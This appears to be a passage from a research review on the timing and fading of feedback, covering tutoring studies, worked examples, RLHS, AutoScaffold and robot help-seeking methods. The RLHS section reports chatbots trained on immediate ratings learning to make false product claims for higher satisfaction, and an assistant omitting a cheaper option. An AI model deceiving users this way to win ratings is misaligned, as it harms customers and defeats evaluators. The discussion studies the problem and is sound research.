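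Smith, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *To wait or not to wait*, also found that the timing of feedback made no difference, in their case to students learning school algebra. They randomly assigned 1,629 students to immediate or delayed feedback during a two-hour intervention in an online tutoring system, and both groups learned. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.14 standard deviations if it splits its students evenly and none drop out.

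These trials are much better evidence about the average effect of timing than any earlier work, and I see no good reason to expect that moving ordinary feedback by a few days would have a large effect either way. They are less informative about self-checking, because two hours of algebra may be too short for students to become dependent on a tutor or to learn to work without one.

### Judging after the consequences

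Much advice is good or bad only because of its consequences, which evaluators may not have seen when they rate it. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has not yet used the product, so the rating is a prediction influenced by the chatbot's own claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF on such ratings rewards a model for raising people's hopes. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before giving their rating.

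They define a user's utility as the total benefit the user gets from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. Foresight value and hindsight value are both averages of this utility, but over different beliefs:

- Foresight value is the utility a person expects, given what that person believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the utility that a world model expects. A world model is a program that predicts what happens next, and here it makes its predictions without relying on the chatbot's claims.

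Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says the shop has no 8K set, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely says that one set has 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set does not have 8K. The false claim therefore scores higher than the truth when feedback is immediate, but lower when feedback comes after the purchase.

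Errors in the world model's predictions add noise to the chatbot's score, but they don't reward deception. The chatbot can't raise its score by making the predictions more optimistic, because its words don't affect them.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in comparing two policies, which shrinks as the evaluator sees more of what follows. If the evaluator sees N later steps, the error is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible benefit in one step and γ is the discount, the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. An evaluator can therefore get most of the gain from waiting well before the last consequence occurs.

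### The shopping-assistant experiment

To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained two small open language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. Each simulated customer needed a particular feature and had three products to choose from. Only the assistant could see the full list of features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose what to buy and picked the better of two shops' assistants. It made 10,000 of these comparisons for training, either right after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase had the required feature.

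The researchers scored true utility much as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase earned less than 1 if the customer could have bought a cheaper suitable product. They then recruited 200 people online to shop with assistants trained in the two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
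| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The simulated results in the table are for Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, until customers would have been far better off buying nothing. Under simulated hindsight, both rose. The assistant trained this way helped customers, but its final utility of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to recommend restaurants and online courses.

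The human study is the more persuasive part. Before people learned whether the product met their requirement, they rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer could not have used those ratings to choose between them. Afterward, the ratings differed by more than a point. The regret rate, the share of buyers who chose to return the product, was nearly three times as high with the assistant trained on immediate feedback.

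However, the training feedback came from a simulated customer rather than real people. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but the true agreement rate could be as low as about 75%. The people in the main study were also shopping for pretend products in a five-minute task. The two assistants were small even by 2025 standards, and more capable models might deceive less readily or more skilfully.

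The simulated consequences were also unusually simple. A world model only has to check a list to predict whether a television has 8K resolution. When the researchers used the small assistant model itself as the world model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which suggests that the method tolerates some error in this setting. Simulating what happens to someone who follows career or medical advice is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

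Waiting for real consequences would avoid that problem but worsen the policy lag that online RLHF reduces. Simulation provides an outcome without the wait, but evaluators still compare every pair, so this argument supports later feedback but not less frequent feedback. Some safety researchers would instead have people approve a model's action before anyone knows its outcome, so that the model gains nothing by manipulating the result.

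Hindsight feedback also can't correct errors that the evaluator never sees. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the racks were adjustable and the customer never learned about the cheaper machine.

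## The case for heavy support early, withdrawn as skill grows

Supporters of immediate feedback and supporters of delayed feedback each recommend one schedule for the whole of training. Supporters of fading think the schedule should change as the learner gains skill. Beginners spend most of their time stuck if they get too little help, but once they are skilled, too much help has them rereading familiar material and gives them no practice at working alone.

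The idea goes back to the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, who wrote about scaffolding in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). The rule of giving more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds comes from this line of research, according to *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Their own programming tutor follows the rule. For example, a student writing a pricing program must decide whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. The tutor first asks about that decision and says where to look for the answer. If the student doesn't use this help, the tutor adds a specific hint, then a contrasting case, and finally gives the answer to that one decision. As soon as the student uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level.

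In a trial with 131 adults, this tutor gave away the full answer in one session in 16. A tutor meant only to ask questions did so in one session in six and frustrated people more. The trial was designed to study how people worked with the tutors, not how much they learned. The rule was difficult to apply because learners often didn't answer the tutor's question, so the tutor had to judge from whatever they wrote instead whether it was safe to reduce support.

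### Faded worked examples

A worked example is a problem presented with its full solution. Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, conclude that beginners learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, but that learners gain more from solving problems as their skill grows. They explain this with cognitive load theory, which is based on the limits of working memory. A beginner solving a problem without an example has to keep the starting point, the goal and the differences between them in mind while searching for a solution, which leaves little attention for learning the method.

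*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, by Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, proposed moving learners from examples to problems gradually, by removing the solution steps one at a time, rather than switching all at once.

Suppose a student has to find the total resistance of a 16-ohm speaker and an 8-ohm speaker, wired in parallel to a 6-volt battery. The solution has three steps:

1. Find the current through each speaker: 6/16 = 0.375 amps and 6/8 = 0.75 amps.
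2. Add the currents: 1.125 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current: 6/1.125 = 5.33 ohms.

With backward fading, the first in a series of three-step problems shows every step. The second problem leaves the last step to the student, the third leaves the last two, and the fourth leaves all three. Forward fading removes the first step first. According to Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006), backward fading had generally worked better in earlier studies.

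### When help starts to hinder

Detailed guidance that helps a beginner can hold back a student who already knows the method. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found it in mathematics, science and procedural tasks. If a printed solution shows how to find the current through each speaker in a circuit, a student who already knows how still has to read that step and reconcile it with their own method, and loses a chance to practise.

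If help harms the best students, rather than just becoming unnecessary, a cautious designer who leaves it in place lowers their scores instead of only wasting some of their time. An average over the whole class may hide the damage.

*The worked-example effect*, by Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, tested whether worked examples still help students who already get support. Researchers had compared the examples with problem solving that offered no help, which might be the only reason they looked good. Schwonke and colleagues added faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor, which already gives hints and corrects errors. In their first experiment, students with the examples acquired about the same skills in less time than students without them.

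That saving did not always reappear. Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues summarise a series of experiments with the same geometry tutor in *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* In two experiments in Freiburg, with 50 and 30 students, those given faded examples finished sooner, and in the smaller experiment they also understood the concepts better. Two further experiments in Pennsylvania, with 45 and 62 students, found no overall difference in learning or time. Faded examples seem to have done no harm in these experiments, but the evidence that they improve on a good tutor is mixed.

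### Fixed against adaptive fading

A fixed schedule removes help at the same rate for everyone, including students who have not understood the last step, while adaptive fading removes it only after the student succeeds. Reisslein and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of 65 high-school students who were new to electrical circuits. Each student practiced for at most 20 minutes on up to eight problems, each with three steps like those above.

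Under fixed fading, students had to solve one more step after every second problem. Under adaptive fading, a student who solved all the missing steps correctly got one more to solve in the next problem. A student who got a step wrong saw that step worked out in the next problem. Everyone then took a paper test without help. Half the test problems had the same structure as the practice problems, and the other half required students to apply the same principles in a different order.

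| Measure | Fixed fading | Adaptive fading |
|---|---|---|
| Score on familiar problems | 86.81 | 94.91 |
| Score on familiar problems, students with lower grades | 77.13 | 94.57 |
| Score on new kinds of problem | 6.91 | 20.15 |
| Worked steps viewed | 12 | 9.61 |
| Steps attempted | 11.41 | 12.06 |
| Practice time | 18 min 10 s | 16 min 20 s |

Adaptive fading produced higher scores on both halves of the test, with less practice time. On familiar problems, only students with lower grades benefited. Those with higher grades scored about 95 under either schedule and had little room to improve. On new kinds of problem, the advantage did not depend on grades, but both groups still did badly.

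The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of adapting support to each student from the effect of withdrawing it faster. An adaptive student who made no mistakes was solving whole problems by the fourth one, while a fixed-schedule student had to wait until the seventh. A faster fixed schedule might have produced some of the same benefit. But the two groups attempted nearly the same number of steps, so extra practice is unlikely to explain all of it. Students took the test right after practice, so the result shows an immediate gain in unaided performance but not how long it lasted.

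Two of the geometry experiments also tested adaptive fading, which depended on the student's answers and explanations of them. Renkl and colleagues report that in a classroom study with 51 students, adaptive fading beat ordinary tutored problem solving on a delayed test by 0.96 standard deviations. In a laboratory study with 57 students, it beat the average of fixed fading and problem solving, both immediately and later. These results don't include a comparison with fixed fading alone.

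Tithi and colleagues tested a different kind of adaptation with 113 students in a logic tutor. Students solved some problems themselves, completed guided examples with missing links, and corrected errors in other examples. One group got these in random order. For a second group, a student model chose between the two kinds of example, giving guided ones to students with weaker mastery. For a third, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on earlier students' records made all the choices. Final test scores averaged 65.7 in the random group and about 72 in each of the other two.

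The scores combined accuracy, speed and solution length, and accuracy alone did not differ significantly. Guided examples made up 25% of the problems under one adaptive method, the student model, and 60% under the other, the learned policy, yet the average scores were almost the same. The student model helped weaker students most, while the learned policy helped stronger students despite giving far more guided examples. That result would not be expected if weaker students simply needed more guidance and stronger students less.

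### How human teachers change their feedback

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied how people teach when nobody tells them how, whereas the tutors above follow rules that researchers wrote or trained. In the study, 104 pairs of teachers and learners played a game of ten levels. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. After each level, the teacher could send the learner chat messages, with no limit on time or wording.

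The researchers used a program to sort the 1,040 messages into three types:

- Descriptive feedback explains what is valuable, for example that light-blue squares score well.
- Imperative feedback says what the learner should have done, such as going to the top left corner.
- Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner did.

Teachers relied more on description at first and shifted toward evaluation as learners improved. On level 6, where learners scored badly, they shifted back toward description. This suggests that teachers were responding to performance, not just to the number of levels played. Across the game, 63% of rounds contained evaluation, 34% description and only 6% instructions.

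These teachers changed the kind of feedback they gave, but the experiment did not test whether the change helped. Testing that would have required another group of teachers who kept giving descriptive feedback throughout. A teacher may also have nothing left to say but "good job" once the learner knows which shapes to collect.

An RLHF preference label is also a form of evaluation, so a model trained on such labels from the start gets the kind of feedback that these teachers gave mostly to learners who were already doing well.

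### Asking for fewer labels as training goes on

Developers can also reduce how often they ask people to judge a model. Christiano and colleagues requested labels at a declining rate as training continued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and influential demonstration of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, give two reasons for collecting labels often at first and less often later. A new reward model starts with random parameters, so early labels keep it from sending the agent in arbitrary directions. Later, longer gaps between labels give the agent time to adapt to the updated reward model, so the behaviour it shows next is more informative.

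The R4 method uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of choices between pairs. It takes one recorded behaviour from each rating class, ranks them by the reward model's scores and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the model's ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly, several classes distinguish degrees of bad behaviour. R4 later merges these classes, which makes the ratings coarser.

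Kharyal and colleagues tested the taper on simulated robots, with a program supplying the ratings. When they removed both the taper and a method for choosing which behaviour to rate, their system, R4, did about as well in two of the three tasks. Either feature alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both brought small improvements. Rival methods given the same two features did no better and sometimes did worse. The researchers also had eight people rate robot behaviour, but only from a fixed set of recordings, so this taper has not been tested with human raters.

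This is weak support for tapering, and the educational case for fading adds little. Students need to practise without help because they will eventually work without it, whereas the policy in RLHF never receives the labels at all. Tapering can be a sensible way to allocate a fixed number of labels if the reward model learns most from the early ones. But it leaves the fewest fresh labels for the late stages, when the policy's outputs differ most from those that people judged at the start. The best schedule could even increase feedback over training, as it should in one robot-arm task.

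### Why hints can help a model learn

A closer counterpart to educational fading is a hint in the model's prompt, which developers remove before the model has to work alone. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. One language model, the teacher, reads the records of another model's training, writes hints for it and withdraws them as it improves. The teacher's parameters never change. The results are evidence about fading, but they do not show how many human labels a model needs, because the hints come from an AI and the rewards come from automatic checks.

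The student model learns by attempting each task several times and comparing the attempts. In the simplest version, a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. The training algorithm computes a signal for each attempt by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the student learns nothing from the reward on that task.

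Suppose each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, so the probability of a useful mixture is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 |

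A hint that raises the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 20% makes the task useful about ten times as often, because a group of attempts is more likely to mix successes and failures. A hint that raises the rate from 50% to 95% makes a mixed group about two thirds less likely. Too much help therefore reduces what the student can learn, even though it makes performance in training look better. This resembles expertise reversal, but there the learner wastes attention on redundant text, whereas here the student model's attempts become too alike to compare.

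Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to a whole class of tasks, using the spread of the scores to measure the learning signal. When a hint raises every task's success rate by the same amount, the signal grows only if the new average rate is below one minus the old one. For a class where the student succeeds 30% of the time, that limit is 70%, so a hint that lifts success to 50% strengthens the signal and one that lifts it to 80% weakens it. Once the student succeeds at least half the time unaided, any hint that raises the rate weakens the signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct the teacher to start withdrawing class-wide hints when the success rate exceeds 50%.

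The formula measures what a student can learn from a prompt that includes the hint, but it does not account for the possibility that the student might learn to rely on the hint. Using the formula alone would mean showing a helpful hint every time. AutoScaffold therefore shows a class-wide hint to at most half of the groups, so that the student also practises without it.

### How AutoScaffold diagnoses, tests and withdraws help

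The main tests used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands. The student was a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the teacher was GPT-5.5. Every ten training steps, the teacher diagnosed failures, proposed hints, validated them and decided what to withdraw.

To diagnose a problem, the teacher can request success rates, read individual attempts, compare all the attempts at one task and look up its own recent decisions. The student did worst at tasks that required heating an object. In four failed attempts, it went to or used the coffee machine or the stove 38 times and never tried the microwave, the only appliance in the game that heats objects.

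The teacher then proposed a new hint telling the student to take the object to the microwave, heat it and put it in the required place once. It also proposed a procedure for tasks with two objects to place, where the student often placed only one.

AutoScaffold tests each class-wide hint on tasks held out of training before using it. The student attempted 30 heating tasks under each condition and succeeded in 6.7% with no hint, 30% with the old hint and 40% with the new one, so the teacher adopted the new hint. On two-object tasks, the student succeeded in 10% with the proposed hint and 13.3% without one, so the teacher dropped the hint, though the difference was only one task in 30. A test of this size can catch a badly harmful hint but can't reliably distinguish a slightly useful hint from a useless one.

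By the next update, unaided success at heating had risen from 6.2% to 16.7%. The heating hint can't account for all of that gain, because unaided success at cleaning tasks rose from 21.6% to 47.4% over the same period with no change to the cleaning hint. The teacher removed the heating hint four updates later.

In another full run, support rose, fell, and then rose again. The teacher wrote broad procedures during the first 50 steps and showed them increasingly often. It withdrew almost all of its help between steps 50 and 80. After that, it added short reminders about particular mistakes and showed more of them in the two-object tasks, which the student still found difficult. A schedule that only reduced help would not have included these reminders.

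### What the hints added

Zhang and colleagues tested every version of the student without hints. The ordinary training method, GiGPO, used the same rewards but no hints at any stage.

| Version | Success in ALFWorld | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9% | +7.2 points |
| Ordinary training (GiGPO) | 86.7% | |
| Hints in every group | 86.0% | −0.7 |
| No choice of evidence and no memory | 85.3% | −1.4 |
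| No validation | 79.8% | −6.9 |
| Fixed hints | 78.6% | −8.1 |

The 86.7% comes from GiGPO's original paper, not a rerun, so small differences in set-up could account for some of the 7.2-point gain. The averages are also calculated differently, as only AutoScaffold's gives the six types of task equal weight. With equal weights, GiGPO's score would be 84.6%, and the gap would be about nine points. The largest gains were in the three types of task where GiGPO did worst, as expected from the formula.

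Without validation, the student scored 14.1 points lower than with the full method and well below ordinary training, in which it got no help. A harmful hint stays in place for at least ten training steps and affects a whole class of tasks, so the student may practise the wrong approach many times before the teacher can correct it.

The 8.1-point loss with fixed hints is harder to interpret because the hints came from an earlier system, Skill0, and were not written for this student. The loss could come from keeping the hints unchanged, from a poor match with the student, or from both. A second experiment separates these causes better. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the researchers made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the teacher's newly revised hints, one with the teacher's previous hints, and one with none. The copy with the revised hints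 did best every time.

This is good evidence for adapting hints to the student. It is less direct evidence for withdrawing them, because no version let the teacher revise its hints freely while preventing it from reducing them. The closest comparison, with hints in every group, suggests that a student needs some practice without help throughout training, which a designer could provide without gradually withdrawing hints.

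### A fixed curriculum for mathematics

QuestA, an earlier method for mathematics, gives the student part of a written solution and asks it to finish the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, it shows the first 50% of each solution for 100 training steps, then the first 25%. This is fixed fading, like the schedule that removed one step from every second circuit problem.

AutoScaffold started with QuestA's problems and partial solutions but let the teacher adjust how much of the solution to show for each problem. On average, the teacher increased the amount from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then reduced it to 26.7% by the end. It showed more for some problems while showing less for others. At step 100, the student had just tried each of 2,560 problems eight times. It had failed every attempt at 575 of them and solved 156 every time, so 29% of the problems gave no learning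 signal. The teacher showed 10 percentage points less of the solution for the problems the student always solved, and 20 points more for those it always failed if it had been seeing a quarter of the solution or less.

The resulting student averaged 62.4% on five sets of competition problems after 350 training steps. QuestA's reported average was 61.1% after 1,100 steps, and ordinary training reached 60.4% after 2,000. The reduction in steps is more impressive than the difference in accuracy, and QuestA still did better on one of the five sets, 60.0% against 58.1%. Part of the reduction may come from short notes about common mistakes, which AutoScaffold's teacher added to some prompts and QuestA did not use. The step counts also exclude the time spent on supervision. In mathematics, each update took about five minutes of the teacher's time and 21 minutes of validation on the training computers,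 while a preset schedule like QuestA's needs neither.

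## The case for feedback only when the learner needs it

On a fixed timetable, learners get feedback on work that is already going well and may get none when they are stuck. Adaptive fading partly solves this problem, but it is still based on the assumption that learners need less help as training goes on. Supporters of feedback on need would drop the timetable and give feedback whenever the learner is struggling, whether early or late in training.

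Giving feedback only when the learner needs it works only if something can detect that need. The detector can be the learner, a teacher who watches, or a rule that a program applies. Suppose a learner takes 100 steps and needs help with five of them. A teacher who comments on every tenth step makes ten comments and, on average, reaches only 0.5 of the five hard steps. A perfect detector would trigger five comments, one for each hard step. A detector that misses half the hard steps and raises a false alarm on one easy step in ten would trigger 12 comments, of which 2.5 would be useful. That is two more comments than the fixed schedule requires, but it reaches five times as many hard steps.

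### Students who decide for themselves

The simplest way to detect when students need help is to let them press a hint button when they are stuck. In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) studied how students used hints in a geometry tutor. Many made repeated errors without asking for help, and many who did ask clicked through the explanations to reach the answer. Students who know little about a topic need help most, but they are often poor judges of when they need it.

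Students can learn to ask for help more sensibly. In *Improving Students' Help-Seeking Skills Using Metacognitive Feedback in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2011), Roll, Aleven and colleagues added a program that commented on how students used the hints. The students got better at using help, but they didn't learn more geometry.

One reason may be that a student who is stuck doesn't always need help. In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, Koedinger and Aleven (2007) call the choice between giving and withholding information the "assistance dilemma". Without help, a student may waste time on a dead end, but giving the student the answer removes the chance to work it out. They argued that there was good evidence for both effects but no theory precise enough to predict the right balance for a given student and task. Without such a theory, designers who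 offer help "when needed" still have to decide how much struggle to allow first.

### A program that decides when students may use AI

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) used a program trained by reinforcement learning to decide when students could use an AI chatbot. The 105 university students in their experiment read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each. One group could use the chatbot throughout, one group never could, and for the third group the program decided when to unlock it for each text.

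The program tracked failed attempts, time spent and earlier use of the chatbot. It learned its rule from simulated students, which the researchers had modelled on a pilot study with nine people. Its reward went up when students finished, when they got access after struggling and when they alternated between working with and without AI. It went down when students got access too early or progressed slowly. The program's definition of need therefore came from the researchers' theories of learning, not from evidence about which students had benefited.

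After an unrelated drawing activity, everyone took a test without AI.

| Measure | Always available | Timed by the program | Never available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (0 to 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Correct judgments of own answers (0 to 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Requests to the chatbot | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |

Timed access to AI clearly worked better than unlimited access, but it did not work better than a ban. The 0.14-point difference between the timed group and the group without AI is uncertain by about one point either way. Rotter and colleagues suggest that timed access may still be better than a ban because students made fewer mistakes during practice, but the difference in mistakes was no longer significant after they adjusted for gender.

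The experiment also can't show that the program's timing was good. Sixteen of the 37 students in the timed group never used the chatbot, so the group may have done better than the unlimited group just because it used less AI. A fourth group with a simple fixed rule, such as access after five minutes, would have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, so students in the unlimited group were not really deciding for themselves when they needed help. Everyone in a session was in the same group, and there were only nine sessions, so differences between sessions could explain some of the gap.

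### A person who watches

Robotics researchers have tested people and machines as detectors more directly. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy a person's actions, but small errors can take it into situations that the person never demonstrated. In interactive imitation learning, a person takes control in those situations, and the robot learns from the corrections.

In human-gated methods, the person decides when to step in. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to train a car to weave between stationary cars. A driver watched, took the wheel when the car seemed unsafe, steered it back to safety and returned control. Only the driver's actions during these recoveries became new training data. An earlier method, DAgger, switched control between person and machine at random, which could make the controls feel delayed and the driver's corrections worse.

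The researchers also used the driver's takeovers to estimate when the system needed help. The driving policy consisted of several neural networks, and they measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at every takeover and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the trained car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as when it started below it.

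The weakness of this design is that someone has to watch all the time, even when nothing is wrong. Kelly and colleagues also warn that it does not suit tasks where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

### A robot that asks

In robot-gated methods, the robot requests help, and the person can do something else between requests. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two triggers for these requests and tests them on a simulated robot that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg.

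- Novelty is high when the robot is in a situation unlike those in its training data. Several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, propose an action, and the program measures how much the proposals vary.
- Risk is high when the robot is unlikely to finish the task. A second model estimates the chance of reaching the goal from the current state, with later success counting for less, and risk is one minus that estimate.

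A ring wedged against the side of the peg shows why the robot needs both. The robot may have seen this position many times, so its policies output similar actions and novelty is low, but it usually fails from there.

The operator chooses how often the robot should ask, here about 1% of the time. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that only 1% of previously visited states exceed each one. In practice, novelty triggered requests 1.15% of the time and risk 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the target. The robot takes back control when it would do roughly what the person is doing and its risk is below the median. This test is stricter than the one for asking, so control doesn't pass rapidly back and forth.

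| Training method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24/100 |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger (robot asks) | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 |

The robot that asked for help learned more than the one whose supervisor chose when to step in. But the robot that asked also got about twice as many human actions per episode, so better timing may not explain the whole difference. The version without novelty also received many human actions but succeeded only 49 times, so more help was not enough by itself.

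Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how long it takes to switch control. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching control and I is the number of actions per intervention. With the figures in the table, the burden per episode is about 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch takes longer than about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the effort of watching, which is the main demand HG-DAgger places on the supervisor.

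That burden was clear when ten people each supervised three robots. The robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, which required people to watch all three at once, and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, which had the robots ask for help. With ThriftyDAgger, people also had time to play a memory game. Having the robot ask makes most sense when one person supervises several machines.

The two designs can also be combined. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a robot to predict when a person would intervene. The robot asks for help less often as it becomes more skilled. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) add that a request is worthwhile only if the person can improve the outcome. Their robot learned from records of how useful past interventions had been. It raised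 fewer unnecessary alerts and supported novice operators better, without making expert operators less effective.

### Asking when progress stalls

Another possible sign of need is a lack of progress. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a method called SPARQ. A simulated robot arm learns to pick up a cube from a table, and at each step it can ask for the correct action. It asks if either of these is true:

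1. Its performance has fallen by more than a set amount.
2. Its performance has not improved for a set number of steps.

It must also have questions left in its budget, and a waiting period must have passed since the last question. A program answered the questions in place of a person.

| Method | Success | Share of budget used | Return after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
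| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched always asking with half as many questions, but random asking did the same with slightly fewer. SPARQ also had the lowest return of the three methods that asked. The penalty of 0.05 points per question had almost no effect on the returns, because halving the number of questions saved only about 0.03 points per episode.

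Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task was deliberately simple. The robot only needed to know the cube's two coordinates, and its reward rose steadily as it got closer, so a correct answer was about equally useful at any time. Short episodes may be an even simpler explanation. The robot that asked at every step asked only 1.33 questions per successful episode, so a typical episode must have lasted one or two steps, which left hardly any choice about when to ask. No method came close to using up its question budget.

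Timing could matter much more in a longer task. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps, the robot can ask five questions, and only one step is difficult. If the robot asked at random, it would ask at that step in 5% of attempts, while with a good trigger it would ask there every time. The two methods would do equally well if a correct answer were equally useful at any step. Once every method always succeeds, the success rate can't show which one timed its questions better.

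The stalling rule would also prompt unnecessary questions even in a harder task, because a robot that has mastered a task stops improving, just like one that is stuck. SPARQ kept asking some questions after it had learned to pick up the cube, and the researchers suggest adding a rule to stop asking once success is high enough.

In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tested a similar idea on harder tasks. Their method uses a reward model to estimate from video how much of the task the robot has completed during a single attempt. One test checks for a sharp drop in this estimate, for example when the robot loses its grip on an object. Another checks for a plateau over a period three times as long, for example when the robot repeatedly fails to grasp an object. A person takes over when either test detects a problem.

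On four tasks with a real robot arm, the final policies succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, compared with 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 44 for another method based on uncertainty. All three methods started from a policy that succeeded in 39. With so few attempts, chance could explain the differences between the methods. The main experiments also didn't test asking at random, which is the most important comparison given SPARQ's results.

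Both progress rules trigger feedback only after something goes wrong. That is acceptable when a robot drops a block, but Li and colleagues note that it limits their method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms learn which actions are bad by trying them. When even one serious mistake is unacceptable, an agent needs to ask a mentor before it acts. If it asked every time, it would never become independent, so theorists have studied whether the share of steps on which it asks can fall towards zero.

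Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are environments in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up. If each guess carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 guesses is about 1 in 22,000.

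The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, make these main assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and shows the agent what it would do before the agent acts.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions without irreversible mistakes.
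- What the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The possible loss is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.
- The agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has already asked about.

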